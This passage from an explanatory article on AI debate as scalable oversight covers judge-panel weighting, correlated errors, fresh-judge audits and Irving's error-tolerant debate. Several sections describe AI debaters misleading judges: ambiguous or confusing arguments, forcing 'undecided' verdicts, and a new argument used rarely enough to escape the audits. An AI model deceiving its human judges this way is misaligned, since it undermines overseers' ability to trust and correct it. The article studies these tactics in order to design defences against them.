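| Cautious, 60% start out right | 2.7 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | B, 62% |
| Pliable, 60% start out right | 1.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | B, 91% |

The verdict for A is sensitive to how often judges start out right. If they start out right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the cautious panel's votes favour B. Known-answer cases that are easier or harder than the real ones could therefore reverse the verdict.

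Judges who read the same transcript will also share some errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the five judges provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. As a rough correction, organisers can multiply the panel's total log-odds by 2.3/5. This lowers the first panel's confidence in A from 83% to 67%. The correction never changes which answer is ahead, but it can leave a case too close to decide.

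### Voting, fresh judges and undecided cases

Organisers count the votes before any discussion because discussion tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate. But this means a judge who noticed something decisive can't tell the others. Each judge could therefore write down the most important fact behind their verdict. If a case remains close, organisers can show these facts, without the votes, to a second group of judges.

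Fresh judges then look at a random sample of changed verdicts. In both experiments with people, about a quarter of verdicts changed during a debate, or about 1.3 per panel of five judges. Sending one in five of the changed verdicts to three fresh judges would increase the total number of verdicts by about 15%.

If fresh judges read the same transcript and switch in the same direction, they confirm that the text moves people that way, but not that the new verdict is correct. Some of them should therefore get a new debate, the original sources or much more time. Cases that experts can settle also become new known-answer cases containing the system's latest arguments.

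A judge can answer "undecided" instead of guessing when the evidence is too weak, and organisers can record it for any panel whose combined confidence falls below a limit, such as 80%. AISI notes that, in theory, people should spend little time on very easy or very hard choices. A judge who is making no progress should therefore pass the case on early, to a specialist or a longer debate. In Google DeepMind's rating study, sending an AI rater's doubtful cases to people improved accuracy, but it did not correct the AI's confident mistakes.

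Besides taking specialists' time, this option could encourage a losing debater in training to make the debate confusing so that the judge answers "undecided". AISI notes that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's early human experiments won with ambiguous language and with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Organisers can remove the incentive by counting an undecided case against whichever side wants the judge to accept a claim, but debaters would then earn nothing for true answers that are hard to defend. When the decision is whether to approve a risky action, the equivalent rule is to withhold approval until someone has decided the case.

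### A test against an adversary

Suppose panels of five cautious judges use the weights from the first row of the table above, and half of the judges across all panels start out right. The AI system then finds a new kind of argument for false answers. This argument misleads 60% of the judges who start out right, and only 10% of those who start out wrong correct themselves.

| Rule | Panels right with ordinary arguments | Panels right with the new argument |
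|---|---|---|
| Majority of first verdicts | 50% | 50% |
| Majority of second verdicts | 76% | 10% |
| Second verdicts, weighted for switches | 80% | 9% |

Weighting the judges' verdicts gains about three points against ordinary arguments. It does not protect against the new argument, because the weights depend on rates that no longer hold for it.

Only the fresh judges can reveal the problem, and only if they can reach the right answer in a way the argument cannot spoil. In this example, 20% of switched verdicts are normally wrong, compared with 86% when the system uses the new argument. If the system used the argument in every case, a few dozen checks would expose the problem. If it used the argument in 5% of cases, the overall share of wrong switches would rise only from 20% to about 25%. Organisers would need roughly 650 checks to detect that reliably, which would take about 2,500 cases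 if they checked one switch in five. Meanwhile, training would reward the argument, making it more common and easier to detect, but the system would already have learned it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts this pattern more generally, because optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also states that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. This procedure has the same weakness, because it can only estimate from past cases how correlated the judges are.

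### Debates that tolerate some judge errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposed changing the debate itself. In the theory behind debate, a very long procedure would settle a hard question by asking people many smaller ones, and a debate lets everyone skip most of that procedure. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of these smaller questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

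One debater, Alice, then tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may also choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and replace the human answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win only with an argument that still holds when the human answers to any such fraction of questions are wrong.

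Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's whole case depends on how people answer one unusual question. Bob can mark that question, reverse the answer and win, even if Alice was right. If she has several separate arguments that depend on different kinds of questions, Bob may not be able to mark enough of them to win. Under this procedure the judge accepts fewer true statements, but those it accepts don't depend on people being right about any one small group of questions.

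Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question separately, resetting its memory each time. Organisers could test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that it does not mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

Irving warns that the fraction means little until organisers say which questions it covers, because trained debaters may steer toward those people get wrong. Organisers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to assume how often people answer them wrongly.

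Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that no experiment could verify ε, because many of the questions people would have to answer have no known answers to check against. Dai also gave an example that makes the scheme look too strict. Suppose the human judge could always say correctly whether a computer program would eventually stop, and the debate was about one program. Bob could mark every question that bears on that program, because those questions are a tiny share of the questions about all programs. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer herself. The example assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, which seems to be the order in the version with Cliff.

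Irving replied that organisers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. If they also know which questions to sample, they can compare these answers with ordinary judges' to learn something about ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks they need, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

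The reply answers only part of Dai's objection. Expert teams can measure the errors that ordinary judges make and experts avoid, but not the errors both groups make. Raising ε until progress stops measures how much error a useful debate can tolerate, which may be less than the error judges make.

A five-judge panel can use a crude version of the idea by accepting a verdict only if it holds when any one judge is removed. In the first example above, A led by 4.7 to 1. Without one of the two judges who switched, the lead falls to about 1.2 to 1, so the organisers would mark the case undecided. This guards against one unreliable judge, but not against an argument that misleads several.

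### Open questions about juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss panels of this kind in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a large question into smaller ones, and the judge rules on only a few of those. As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, systematic errors by a judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a varied jury might reduce the danger. It raises four questions about designing such a jury:

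- How should the jury use its members' confidence?
- How varied should the members be?
- Should they deliberate?
- Should people and AI models sit on the same jury?

The procedure here rescales and caps judges' confidence and counts votes before any discussion. It does not cover how to choose a varied panel. One approach is to use the known-answer cases to find judges who make different mistakes, and to prefer them to slightly more accurate judges who tend to be wrong on the same cases. This worked for panels of language models, but nobody has tried it with people judging AI debates.

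Juries that mix people and language models are harder to assess. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed a debate with two language models did not improve significantly. Carro and colleagues also cite Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than groups of only people or only models. People's opinions tend to vary more, while individual models tend to be more accurate, so a mixed group can benefit from both. But the groups in that study were not judging a system trained to win their votes. If models join a panel, organisers should measure how correlated the models' errors are before giving each one a full vote.

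Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that a jury must withstand the worst claims an adversary could make, not only typical ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern only the average case. A worst-case test would train an AI system against the complete procedure, including the weights, the caps and the rule for undecided cases, and let it choose which false answers to defend. Organisers would then count how many false answers the procedure accepts.
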